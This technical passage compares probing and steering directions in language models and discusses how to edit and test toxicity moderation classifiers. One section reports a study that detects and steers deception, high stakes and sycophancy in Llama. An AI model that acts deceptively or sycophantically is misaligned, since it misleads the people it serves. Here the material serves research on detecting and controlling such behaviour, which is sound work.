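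### From the detector to the mean difference in small steps

Sadeghi and Becker compared reading and steering directions in the middle layers in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Earlier studies had tested a trained probe against the mean difference. They tested a whole family of directions between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹·Δμ

When λ is small, the direction corrects for correlated noise as the Fisher discriminant does. As λ grows, the correction shrinks and the direction approaches Δμ. In the insult example, the direction subtracts 0.8 of slang for each unit of insult at λ = 0, 0.4 at λ = 1 and 0.07 at λ = 10. The study gives λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance, which is 1 in the example.

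The researchers tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. For truthfulness, they measured how much a push widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer to a question and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so they compared directions at push strengths that gave the same side effect, defined as the average change in next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

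In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a much worse detector, at 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for 60 combinations in all. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering were nearer the mean difference than the best directions for detection, though in four of the 59 the best ranges overlapped. The 60 results aren't independent confirmations, because they come from only three models and two datasets.

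The location of the optimum is a more stable finding than the size of the loss from using a detector. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. In the main test, the probe read different texts from the ones that the researchers steered. In the matched test, it read the same kind of text:

| Concept and model | Main test | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
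| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The detector-like direction usually steers worse than the mean difference, sometimes by a factor of five, but in one case it steered better. This happened mainly because the mean difference was weak. Its effect in Gemma fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Even then, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

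Most of the curve follows from geometry. Suppose that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour. The effect of a direction w relative to the mean difference is then

(a_w / a_Δμ) × cos(w, Δμ)

where a_w and a_Δμ are the strengths at which the two pushes reach the allowed side effect. At λ = τ, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. This predicts effects of 0.33 to 0.63. Across the whole family, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The noise correction that makes the detector accurate thus takes up much of the push and adds little to the behaviour. For sentiment, the measured effects were larger than predicted, so some of that correction did steer.

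The detector's direction and the mean difference had more similar effects for a third concept, whether the model can reach a correct answer to a factual question. Pushing the models towards "unknown" made them abstain more often on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. In Qwen, the detector's direction raised abstention on these questions by 28 percentage points and the mean difference raised it by 30. In Gemma, both raised it by 18. The gap was large only in Llama, where the detector's direction raised abstention by 32 points and the mean difference by 44.

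In the same experiment, Sadeghi and Becker also used the detector for what it was trained to do. They pushed along the mean difference, but only on questions that the detector flagged. They compared this with a weaker push on every question, with the strength chosen to spoil equally many correct answers. The gated push increased abstention on the uncertain errors more in all three models, by 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma. The detector's weights determine only when to steer, since the direction comes from the mean difference. A gate based on the model's uncertainty about its first word did better than the detector in Llama, so the benefit doesn't always require a probe.

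Detecting and steering also differ when a direction is moved from one model to another. If a matrix M maps the activations of model A to those of model B, a push δ becomes Mδ. A probe needs the transpose of the reverse map, for the same reason that a weight halves when its latent doubles. With each direction mapped by its own rule, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and the mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. The probes did better in 11 of 12 transfers. A detector that transfers well evidently doesn't guarantee that the matching steering vector will, although part of the loss in steering may be because the maps fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text.

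### Perfect detection with little control

The mean difference can fail as well. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

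The detecting direction and the controlling direction are both built from rows of the model's output layer. The detecting direction is the average row for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row for confident ones, such as "The". The controlling direction is built the same way, using words that begin a refusal to answer, such as "cannot", minus words that begin an answer, such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. Unrelated vectors with this many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the two directions are aligned, but only very slightly.

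Adding the detecting direction cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, so "failed control" is too strong for this vector. Other detectors did worse. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying it by up to 50 produced no additional refusals. The mean difference between activations for invented and real things also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model fabricate more. Its cosine with the controlling direction was −0.06, and Galeone and colleagues suggest that it captured differences in how the prompts were built. The mean difference did better in Sadeghi and Becker's tests, but that is only a tendency among the concepts they studied, so an engineer still has to check whether adding the vector increases or reduces the intended behavior.

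By contrast, one vector could both detect and change Gemma's output format. When asked for JSON, Gemma always wrapped it in code-block marks. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output row for the code mark from the row for the opening brace of plain JSON. The resulting vector distinguished the two formats in the activations, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the marks from every answer. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

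This vector is part of the model's own output weights, as in the theory of Park and colleagues. The behaviour is a choice between two tokens, and the researchers edited the activation close to where the model makes that choice. The later layers use the activation almost as the detector does, so the detector's weights work well for steering the model.

Galeone and colleagues found that an engineer can't tell whether a behaviour is steerable by measuring the angle between the detecting and controlling directions. When they built a detector for output format from activations instead of output rows, it was nearly at right angles to the vector that controls format effectively, so the cosine was close to zero for this steerable behaviour too. The apparent perfect alignment arose only because they had used the same vector to detect and control format.

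There is also no single detecting direction to measure from, because many directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can tell the same two groups apart. The two detectors for invented names both picked them out almost perfectly, yet the cosine between the detectors was just 0.11. The models' behaviour also varies independently of the angle. Across four models from three families, the cosine between the directions built from output rows ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, but Llama-3.2-1B declined every question about an invented thing while Gemma answered most of them.

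The researchers propose that a better criterion is whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The controlling direction's AUROC was about 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented names. With only two behaviours tested, this criterion is still a hypothesis. It also can't be used to predict whether a behaviour is steerable, because it requires a direction that already steers it.

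Galeone and colleagues partly closed the gap by rotating the detecting direction 15° towards the controlling one. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, while the model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real names. But on these questions they compared the rotated vector only with no intervention. In a smaller test with 20 invented names, every angle from 0° to 90° gave refusal rates between 80% and 90%, so the rotation may not have mattered much.

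### A behaviour for which the ranking reverses

Bajwa and Poesio tested deception, high stakes and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They used mean differences, logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe) and attention probes as both detectors and steering vectors. To measure steering, they had the model read a transcript without the behaviour and asked it whether the behaviour was present. If PD is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

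(PD steered − PD without the behaviour) / (PD with the behaviour − PD without the behaviour)

A value of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model judged the steered transcript the same way it judges transcripts that do contain the behaviour.

The split between detection and steering also held for deception and high stakes. Logistic regression detected high stakes best in real conversations, with an AUROC of 0.774 compared with 0.737 for the mean difference. At the highest steering strength, however, the mean difference had an effect of 1.34, the attention probe 0.68 and logistic regression 0.32. On one deception test, adding the logistic-regression direction made the model slightly less likely to call the transcript deceptive (−0.087), while adding the mean difference made it slightly more likely (+0.046). This matches the last column of the insult table, which describes a detector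 whose weights push the wrong way, though an effect this small could have other causes.

The ranking may partly reflect how Bajwa and Poesio scaled the vectors. They meant one unit of steering to cover the gap between the average activations with and without the behaviour. Only the mean difference can move one average exactly onto the other. A push along another direction can close the gap only in that direction's score, and this push is shorter than the mean difference. On high-stakes prompts, the model's writing became less coherent as the push along the mean difference increased, but its coherence stayed flat under the other two directions. This suggests that the mean difference was the stronger intervention. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this problem by comparing directions at equal side effects.

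For sycophancy, the result reversed. The mean difference at the last token was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic questions, but the attention probe's direction steered best, with an effect of 0.77. The mean difference used for steering had an effect of −0.92 at one unit.

This may be due more to the data than to the behaviour. In the sycophancy examples, the assistant's replies follow a template and differ mainly in the last content word, which either repeats the user's false claim or corrects it. The researchers built the steered mean difference by averaging over all tokens, which dilutes the effect of that word, whereas the attention probe had learned to concentrate on it. They never steered with the last-token mean difference, which was the best detector, so it isn't known whether it would have steered poorly here.

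A vector that changes how a model judges a text should not be counted as one that changes what it writes, because the two can respond differently. Bajwa and Poesio also had the steered model write replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10. On the real conversations, where the mean difference had its effect of 1.34 on the model's judgement, the rating for high stakes rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, the mean difference at one unit made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, yet the rating of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. The coherence of those replies dropped to 4.17, so part of the increase may reflect damaged text. The ratings come from only 24 replies per setting, and nobody compared the judge with human raters.

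### SAE features that read and features that write

An engineer can add the decoder direction of an SAE feature instead of a detector's weights, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that choosing a feature because it is active on insults, for example, is often not enough to steer the model. The paper distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which mainly make the model produce certain words.

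To tell them apart, they first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights, after normalisation, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the words that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and compute

output score = P after − P before, with P = (1 − r/V)·p

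Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model likely to produce a token that the feature's decoder direction points to.

In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third tended to have the opposite. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". The later layers apparently processed the edited activation as if the previous word had been "primary" and continued the text from that word.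 Steering with a feature in layer 22 that had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0 made the model write fluently about hair.

Arad and colleagues then tested the output score on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well they express the concept, how fluent they are and how well they follow instructions. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An earlier study had reported overall scores of 0.19 for SAE features in layer 20 of the larger model and 0.14 in layer 31. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, they reached 0.55 and 0.47, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement.

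The filter accounts for only part of that. Without it, their own runs scored 0.29 and 0.39 in the two layers, so filtering multiplied the scores by 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, while the figures for other methods come from the full benchmark. The mean difference scored 0.32 and 0.16 in the earlier study, and prompting the model scored 1.08 and 1.07.

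Jørgensen and Hansen give the more favourable evidence. They treated each SAE feature as a detector that marks a text as positive if the feature is active on more than a certain share of its tokens. They compared the results with the tags users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". After removing rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches between feature and tag for each forum. They also chose a separate clamping value for each feature.

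On several forums, features selected this way steered Gemma-2-9B-it about as well as the benchmark's LoRA fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, performance fell only modestly. They had expected a larger drop, because a feature that correlates with a topic may not cause the model to write about it.

This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who conclude that the words that activate a feature do little to predict whether it steers the model. But the two studies measure detection differently. Arad and colleagues' input score is high for features that respond to particular words, and those features are concentrated in early layers. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that track the topic of a whole post, used layers 17 and 32 of 42, and kept only the closest matches for common topics. A feature that follows a topic through a long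 text may be more likely to affect what the model writes next than one that responds to a single word such as "primary".

Neither study supports adding a detector's weights to the model. Jørgensen and Hansen used detection to choose the feature, but steered with its decoder direction. The equivalent for an insult detector built on SAE latents would be to take the latents with large weights as candidates and steer with their decoder directions instead of w. The candidates would still need checking, because correlated latents can get large weights for cancelling noise, as slang did in the harassment detector.

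## Side effects in moderation and how to test an edit

An edit can change a score as planned and still make a moderation system worse, because real harassment often activates the same latents as the false alarms a team wants to remove. The size of the damage also depends on which texts the system receives.

### One edit, five mixes of text

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) switched off some attention heads in toxicity classifiers to make the classifiers more robust. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, separately on Jigsaw, which contains comments by people, and ToxiGen, which contains statements generated by GPT-3. In each of the four resulting classifiers, they set the outputs of two of the 144 attention heads to zero. This is a clamp on latents, and setting the weights that read those two heads to zero would give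 the same scores and therefore the same side effects.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the edit cost on ordinary texts. Negative numbers are gains.

| Share of toxic texts | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 1.67 | −0.63 | 2.35 |
| 30% | 5.15 | 10.87 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 9.62 | 19.53 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 14.28 | 27.93 | 1.45 | −0.22 |
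| 90% | 18.63 | 36.88 | 1.82 | −1.03 |

The mix matters because accuracy is an average over toxic and harmless texts. If p is the share of toxic texts, then

cost = p × (cost on toxic texts) + (1 − p) × (cost on harmless texts)

For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, a straight line through the five figures implies that the edit lowers accuracy by about 41 points on toxic texts and raises it by about 2.5 points on harmless ones. The two heads mainly helped the classifier recognise toxicity, and without them it flags fewer texts of both kinds. Only 7.9% of texts in Jigsaw's natural mix are toxic, so the edit lowered overall accuracy there by just 0.6 points. A classifier that never flags anything would be 92.1% accurate on the same texts, so a team that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the damage.

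On ToxiGen, RoBERTa shows the opposite pattern, losing about 2.7 points on harmless texts and gaining about 1.5 on toxic ones. Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that one of its heads biases the output towards "non-toxic", so switching that head off makes the classifier flag more texts.

They also chose heads on a random half of their data and tested them on the other half. The gain in robustness differed by less than one point, which is good evidence that the choice of heads wasn't a fluke. But this test couldn't have revealed the side effect in the table, because two random halves contain the same mix of toxic and harmless texts. A team can avoid the problem by measuring the side effect separately on each kind of text and then calculating the overall effect for any mix it expects.

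Raising the threshold also makes the classifier miss more toxic texts and flag fewer harmless ones. To find out whether an edit does more than that, a team can compare the edited classifier with the unedited one, setting the unedited one's threshold so that both flag the same number of texts.

### Steering everywhere, or only where the feature is active

The texts on which an edit acts also matter when a team steers the language model itself. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tried to make GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B write less toxic text by subtracting the decoder directions of toxicity-related SAE features. With x_t as the activation at token t and d as a decoder direction, all three versions use the same formula:

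edited activation = x_t − α·d

Constant steering applies the edit at every token of every text. Per-input steering applies it at every token of a text, but only if the feature is active somewhere in that text. Per-token steering applies it only at the tokens where the feature is active, which here means above 10% of its maximum.

Constant steering is equivalent to changing a bias. The conditional versions resemble a weight edit because they have no effect on texts without the feature. They aren't equal to a weight edit, though, because they subtract the same amount whenever the feature passes the cut-off, while a weight edit has a larger effect where the latent is larger. Ablating the feature, which Goyal and colleagues also tried, does have an effect proportional to the latent.

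On GPT-2, constant steering at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at the two highest strengths. But at strengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all the text was incoherent, which partly explains the low toxicity. Per-input and per-token conditional steering both largely preserved fluency, but toxicity was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with the per-token version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

All three versions had milder side effects in Gemma. Constant steering lowered toxicity to 0.11 at the highest strength with little loss of fluency, and the conditional versions were nearly as effective. Of the conditional versions, per-token steering worked better at layer 20 and per-input steering worked better at layer 10. Ablation lowered toxicity by only 0.05 to 0.08. The comparison between constant and per-token steering isn't entirely even, because the constant version used the single most effective feature, while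 the per-token version subtracted every active toxic feature.

At the highest edit strength, GPT-2's accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most about 6%, although almost everything it wrote was incoherent. A test for side effects has to measure what the edit might break, which here was the coherence of the model's writing.

### Toxicity and topic overlap

Some side effects are unavoidable because the unwanted concept overlaps with content a team wants to keep. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) studied erasure, which means changing a representation so that no classifier can recover a concept from it. They took activations from Qwen2.5-7B for equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts, and automatically clustered the prompts into 20 topics.

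Topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, and a probe on the unedited activations reached 86.8%, so topic accounts for more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Complete erasure would have to bring every probe down to 50%, which would require deleting information about the topic. A moderation team that removes every latent correlated with toxicity has the same problem, because some of those latents probably represent subjects such as religion or politics.

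An edit can change a probe's classification while leaving toxicity detectable. When Simai and colleagues added a fixed vector to toxic activations, an existing toxicity probe classified 99.4% of them as non-toxic, but a new probe trained on edited activations recognised toxicity with 100% accuracy. The edit had moved the toxic activations to where the old probe didn't recognise them. As a side effect, an existing topic probe's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 40.1%.

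Their own method passes the activation through an autoencoder that receives the toxicity label separately, so the compressed representation doesn't need to contain it. The edit changed the old probe's classification of 92.9% of toxic activations. A new probe reached only 77.1% accuracy, much closer to the 71.4% achievable from topic alone. Topic accuracy was 44.8%, so this edit also lost some content.

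### What a team can predict before making the edit

In a linear classifier, a latent's column of readout weights gives its effect on every head, so finding the side effects on the scores requires no experiment. There is no equivalent list of effects for a feature inside a language model. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether easily computed statistics about a feature can predict the side effects instead.

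Duan steered with 300 SAE features in each of four models and measured the stability and collateral spread of each edit. Stability is how consistently an edit changes the next-token scores in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is how many features in a later layer change along with it. The predictors, taken from the unedited model and its SAE, included how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, how often it is active together with them, and how strongly its direction affects the output tokens.

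The predictions ranked features in roughly the right order. Their rank correlation with the measured values (1 is a perfect ranking) was 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of other features changed. The most informative single statistic in GPT-2 was crowding among decoder directions, while for collateral spread in Llama-3.1-8B it was the effect on output tokens.

Duan then ranked features the predictor had not seen and steered with the top and bottom ones on new texts. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more stable (0.61 versus 0.54) and changed fewer other features per unit of effect (3.5 versus 4.0). In Llama, they changed fewer other features (0.21 versus 0.28) but were no more stable. In Pythia-70M, they did better only on stability, and in Gemma-2-2B, they did only slightly better on collateral spread.

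The groups contained only 25 to 32 features, and the texts came from Wikipedia, where insults and threats are rare. A moderation team could fit the predictor to its own model and use such a ranking to decide which features to test first, but it would still have to test the edit.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

An edit changes the distribution of scores, so the old threshold produces different error rates. A threshold can also fail to give the intended error rates without an edit. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold chosen for a given false-alarm rate depends on the harmless texts used to choose it, and that curated prompts can differ greatly from real traffic.

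*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents whose threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies during calibration. On new legitimate replies, with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 (8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from another. Zero in 192 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.6%, so chance doesn't explain the higher rates. The stricter threshold also cut the number of real problems detected for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

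Calibration is a related problem. A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measures miscalibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. For one moderation guard, the average gap was 4.3%, and dividing all its scores by a single constant reduced it to 1.5%. In a linear classifier, this correction is also a weight edit, because it divides every weight and the bias by that constant. It doesn't change how the texts are ranked, so it can't undo an edit that did.

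Adjusting the threshold helps only if the scores are spread out. In the same study, 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before answering were almost exactly 0 or 1. The guard kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Teams that use somebody else's classifier may also have to recalibrate when it changes. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that custom policies based on its category scores may need recalibration.

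### Redundant features and extreme values

Sometimes an edit does too little because other features carry the same evidence. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selected eight SAE features that mark relevant regions of aircraft photographs. Suppressing any one of them where it was most active never changed the classifier's prediction on the 50 images that activated that feature most.

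Wider SAEs can make steering less effective by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. When Goyal and colleagues replaced an SAE of about 16,000 features with one of about 65,000, the steered Gemma model's toxicity was 0.062 higher on average. Steering with the sum of the toxic features' directions reduced the difference to 0.01.

A general feature can also fail to activate on some examples of its concept. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how an SAE may learn one latent for India and another for "Asia except India", which reduces the number of active latents. If an insult latent has a similar gap for racist insults, halving it has no effect on those texts. The obvious remedy is to check which related latents are active on the missed texts and edit them together.

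Stronger edits are riskier. Goyal and colleagues subtracted up to 2.5 times a feature's maximum value. If the maximum is 10 and the feature is at 2, this changes its contribution to −23, which no text could have produced. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a steering study in which 44.7% to 100% of edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE. Such activations may damage the output because later layers never learned to handle them. Xu and colleagues propose the same explanation for the decline they measured.

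Extreme latent values don't always do harm, though. In *MoRFI* (2026), the edits that best restored a fine-tuned model's factual accuracy pushed latents well past their levels both before and after fine-tuning. The average improvement was 23.0% on the data used to choose the edit strengths and 21.2% on new data. An out-of-range latent is therefore a reason to check the output carefully, but the output may well be fine.

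### Meanings that drift after retraining

A detector's weights and a feature's decoder direction are specific to one model's activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan trained linear probes on two models, updated the models in twelve ways, and ran the old probes on the new activations. Storing the models' weights with fewer bits lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more for only 1% to 3% of the probes. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered it that much for 43% of the probes, and a LoRA variant that fine-tunes a compressed model did so for 54%.

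AUROC understates the problem at the strict thresholds that moderation systems use. Across all the updates, the median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 of AUROC, but its recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell by 10 percentage points.

Newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still there. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through both models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. If the map is linear with matrix A, this latent edit has an exactly equivalent readout edit, so an engineer can store it by replacing the probe's weights w with Aᵀw.

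In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes on a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and a linear map plus a constant restored them in all nine cases. An edit therefore needs retesting after every fine-tuning run. Realigning a direction with a map doesn't guarantee that the model still uses the feature in the same way.

SAE features can also change when only the SAE is retrained. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating a feature has the same effect as ablating its closest match in a second SAE, trained from another random start. Its criterion accepts a match with only half the original effect, which is too loose for moderation because half the effect can leave many verdicts unchanged.

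### Testing an edit on five messages

The toy moderation classifier is small enough to show a complete test. Suppose the team wants fewer false alarms on quoted insults and considers halving the influence of the insult latent on harassment. It can halve the latent, or halve the latent's weight in the harassment head. The test uses five messages that played no part in choosing the edit:

| Message | Insult, threat, quotation | Harassment before | Harassment after either edit | Violence before, and after the weight edit | Violence after the latent edit |
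|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quoted insult | 1.5, 0, 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −2.25 | −2.63 |
| B: insult and threat | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| C: direct insult | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1.63 |
| D: severe insult, veiled threat | 2, 0.4, 0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| E: severe insult, quoted | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 |

**The latent edit and the weight edit** give the same harassment scores on all five messages, as they should in a linear head. In a real system, the comparison has to include any normalisation and pooling. If the scores differ, either something nonlinear separates the latent from the score, the engineer changed only some of the latent's weights, or the latent edit missed some tokens. The team then can't substitute one edit for the other until it finds the cause.

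Small differences in output may be noise. When Simai and colleagues ran the same unedited model on two types of GPU, 232 of 1,000 generated continuations differed. Both edits should therefore run on the same hardware, and running the unedited system twice shows how much variation to expect.

**Another test is whether the effects of two edits add up.** On message E, halving the insult latent changes the harassment score by −2, and deleting the quotation latent changes it by +1. Making both edits changes it by −1, the sum of the two. A mismatch would point to an interaction between the latents, and the team would have to test the edits in the combination it plans to deploy. The test requires edits to different latents. Halving both the insult latent and its weight leaves a quarter of the contribution, so the effects don't add up even in a linear head.

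**The team should check that the edit moves every score in the same direction.** Halving the insult latent lowers the harassment score of every message in the table. If it raised some scores, the latent's effective weight would have different signs on different inputs. The team should then find out what those messages have in common and limit the edit to other messages, or choose a different latent.

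**One test is to list the change in every output head.** The latent edit lowers all five violence scores, and message D loses its violence flag although it contains a threat. The weight edit changes only one cell of the readout matrix, so it doesn't change the violence scores. If the latent edit changes heads other than the intended one, a team can switch to the weight edit, unless it wants all the categories to move together.

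**Recompute the error rates at the deployed thresholds.** Messages A and E are harmless quotations, while B, C and D are harassment. B and D are also threats that the violence head should flag. The system flags a message when its score is above 0:

| Edit | Quotations wrongly flagged as harassment | Harassment missed | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Halve the insult latent | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
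| Halve the harassment weight on insult | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Change the harassment weight on quotation from −1 to −2.5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Both versions of the original plan remove the false alarm but miss two of the three harassing messages. A new threshold wouldn't have helped, because B, C and E all had a score of 1 before the edit. The quotation latent distinguishes E, and giving that latent a more negative weight corrects the error without causing another. A failure at this last step often means that the team has edited the wrong latent.

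Five messages are too few to establish an error rate. If a team sees no false alarms among n harmless texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so confirming a rate below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 harmless texts. The team should draw the texts from current traffic and count errors separately for each kind of abuse. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for toxicity moderation, tracks specific kinds of harm as well as overall traffic, because coded language or abuse of one group can increase while overall traffic hardly changes.

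For SAE features inside a language model, it also helps to compare each ablation with ablations of random features that are active about as often and as strongly, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does. Removing nine selected features reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. If the random ablations had reduced accuracy as much, the researchers couldn't have attributed the drop to what the selected features represent.

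### Weight edit, latent edit or retraining

A weight edit suits latents that are correct but count for too much or too little, as with the quotations. When the encoder has computed the wrong latent values for a message, a latent edit is more suitable. A latent edit is also convenient for a trial, because an engineer can apply it to some of the traffic and remove it without changing the stored weights.

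Neither edit helps if the latents don't contain the distinction the team needs. Suppose somebody quotes their own earlier insult in order to repeat it to the same person. If this message has exactly the same latents as message E, every classifier that reads only these latents will give both messages the same score. The team would then need a new latent, which usually means retraining the encoder.

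Retraining has side effects too. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried to make their classifiers more robust by retraining them on additional examples. On Jigsaw, this lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa, while switching off two heads lowered it by 0.2 and 0.6 and made the classifiers at least as robust. On ToxiGen, retraining slightly raised ordinary accuracy and made the classifiers much more robust than switching off heads did. According to the researchers, the results differ because classifiers trained on Jigsaw depend heavily on a single head, while those trained on ToxiGen spread the task over many. An internal edit is therefore most promising when a classifier relies mainly on a few components, which a team can check by ablating components one at a time before deciding to retrain.
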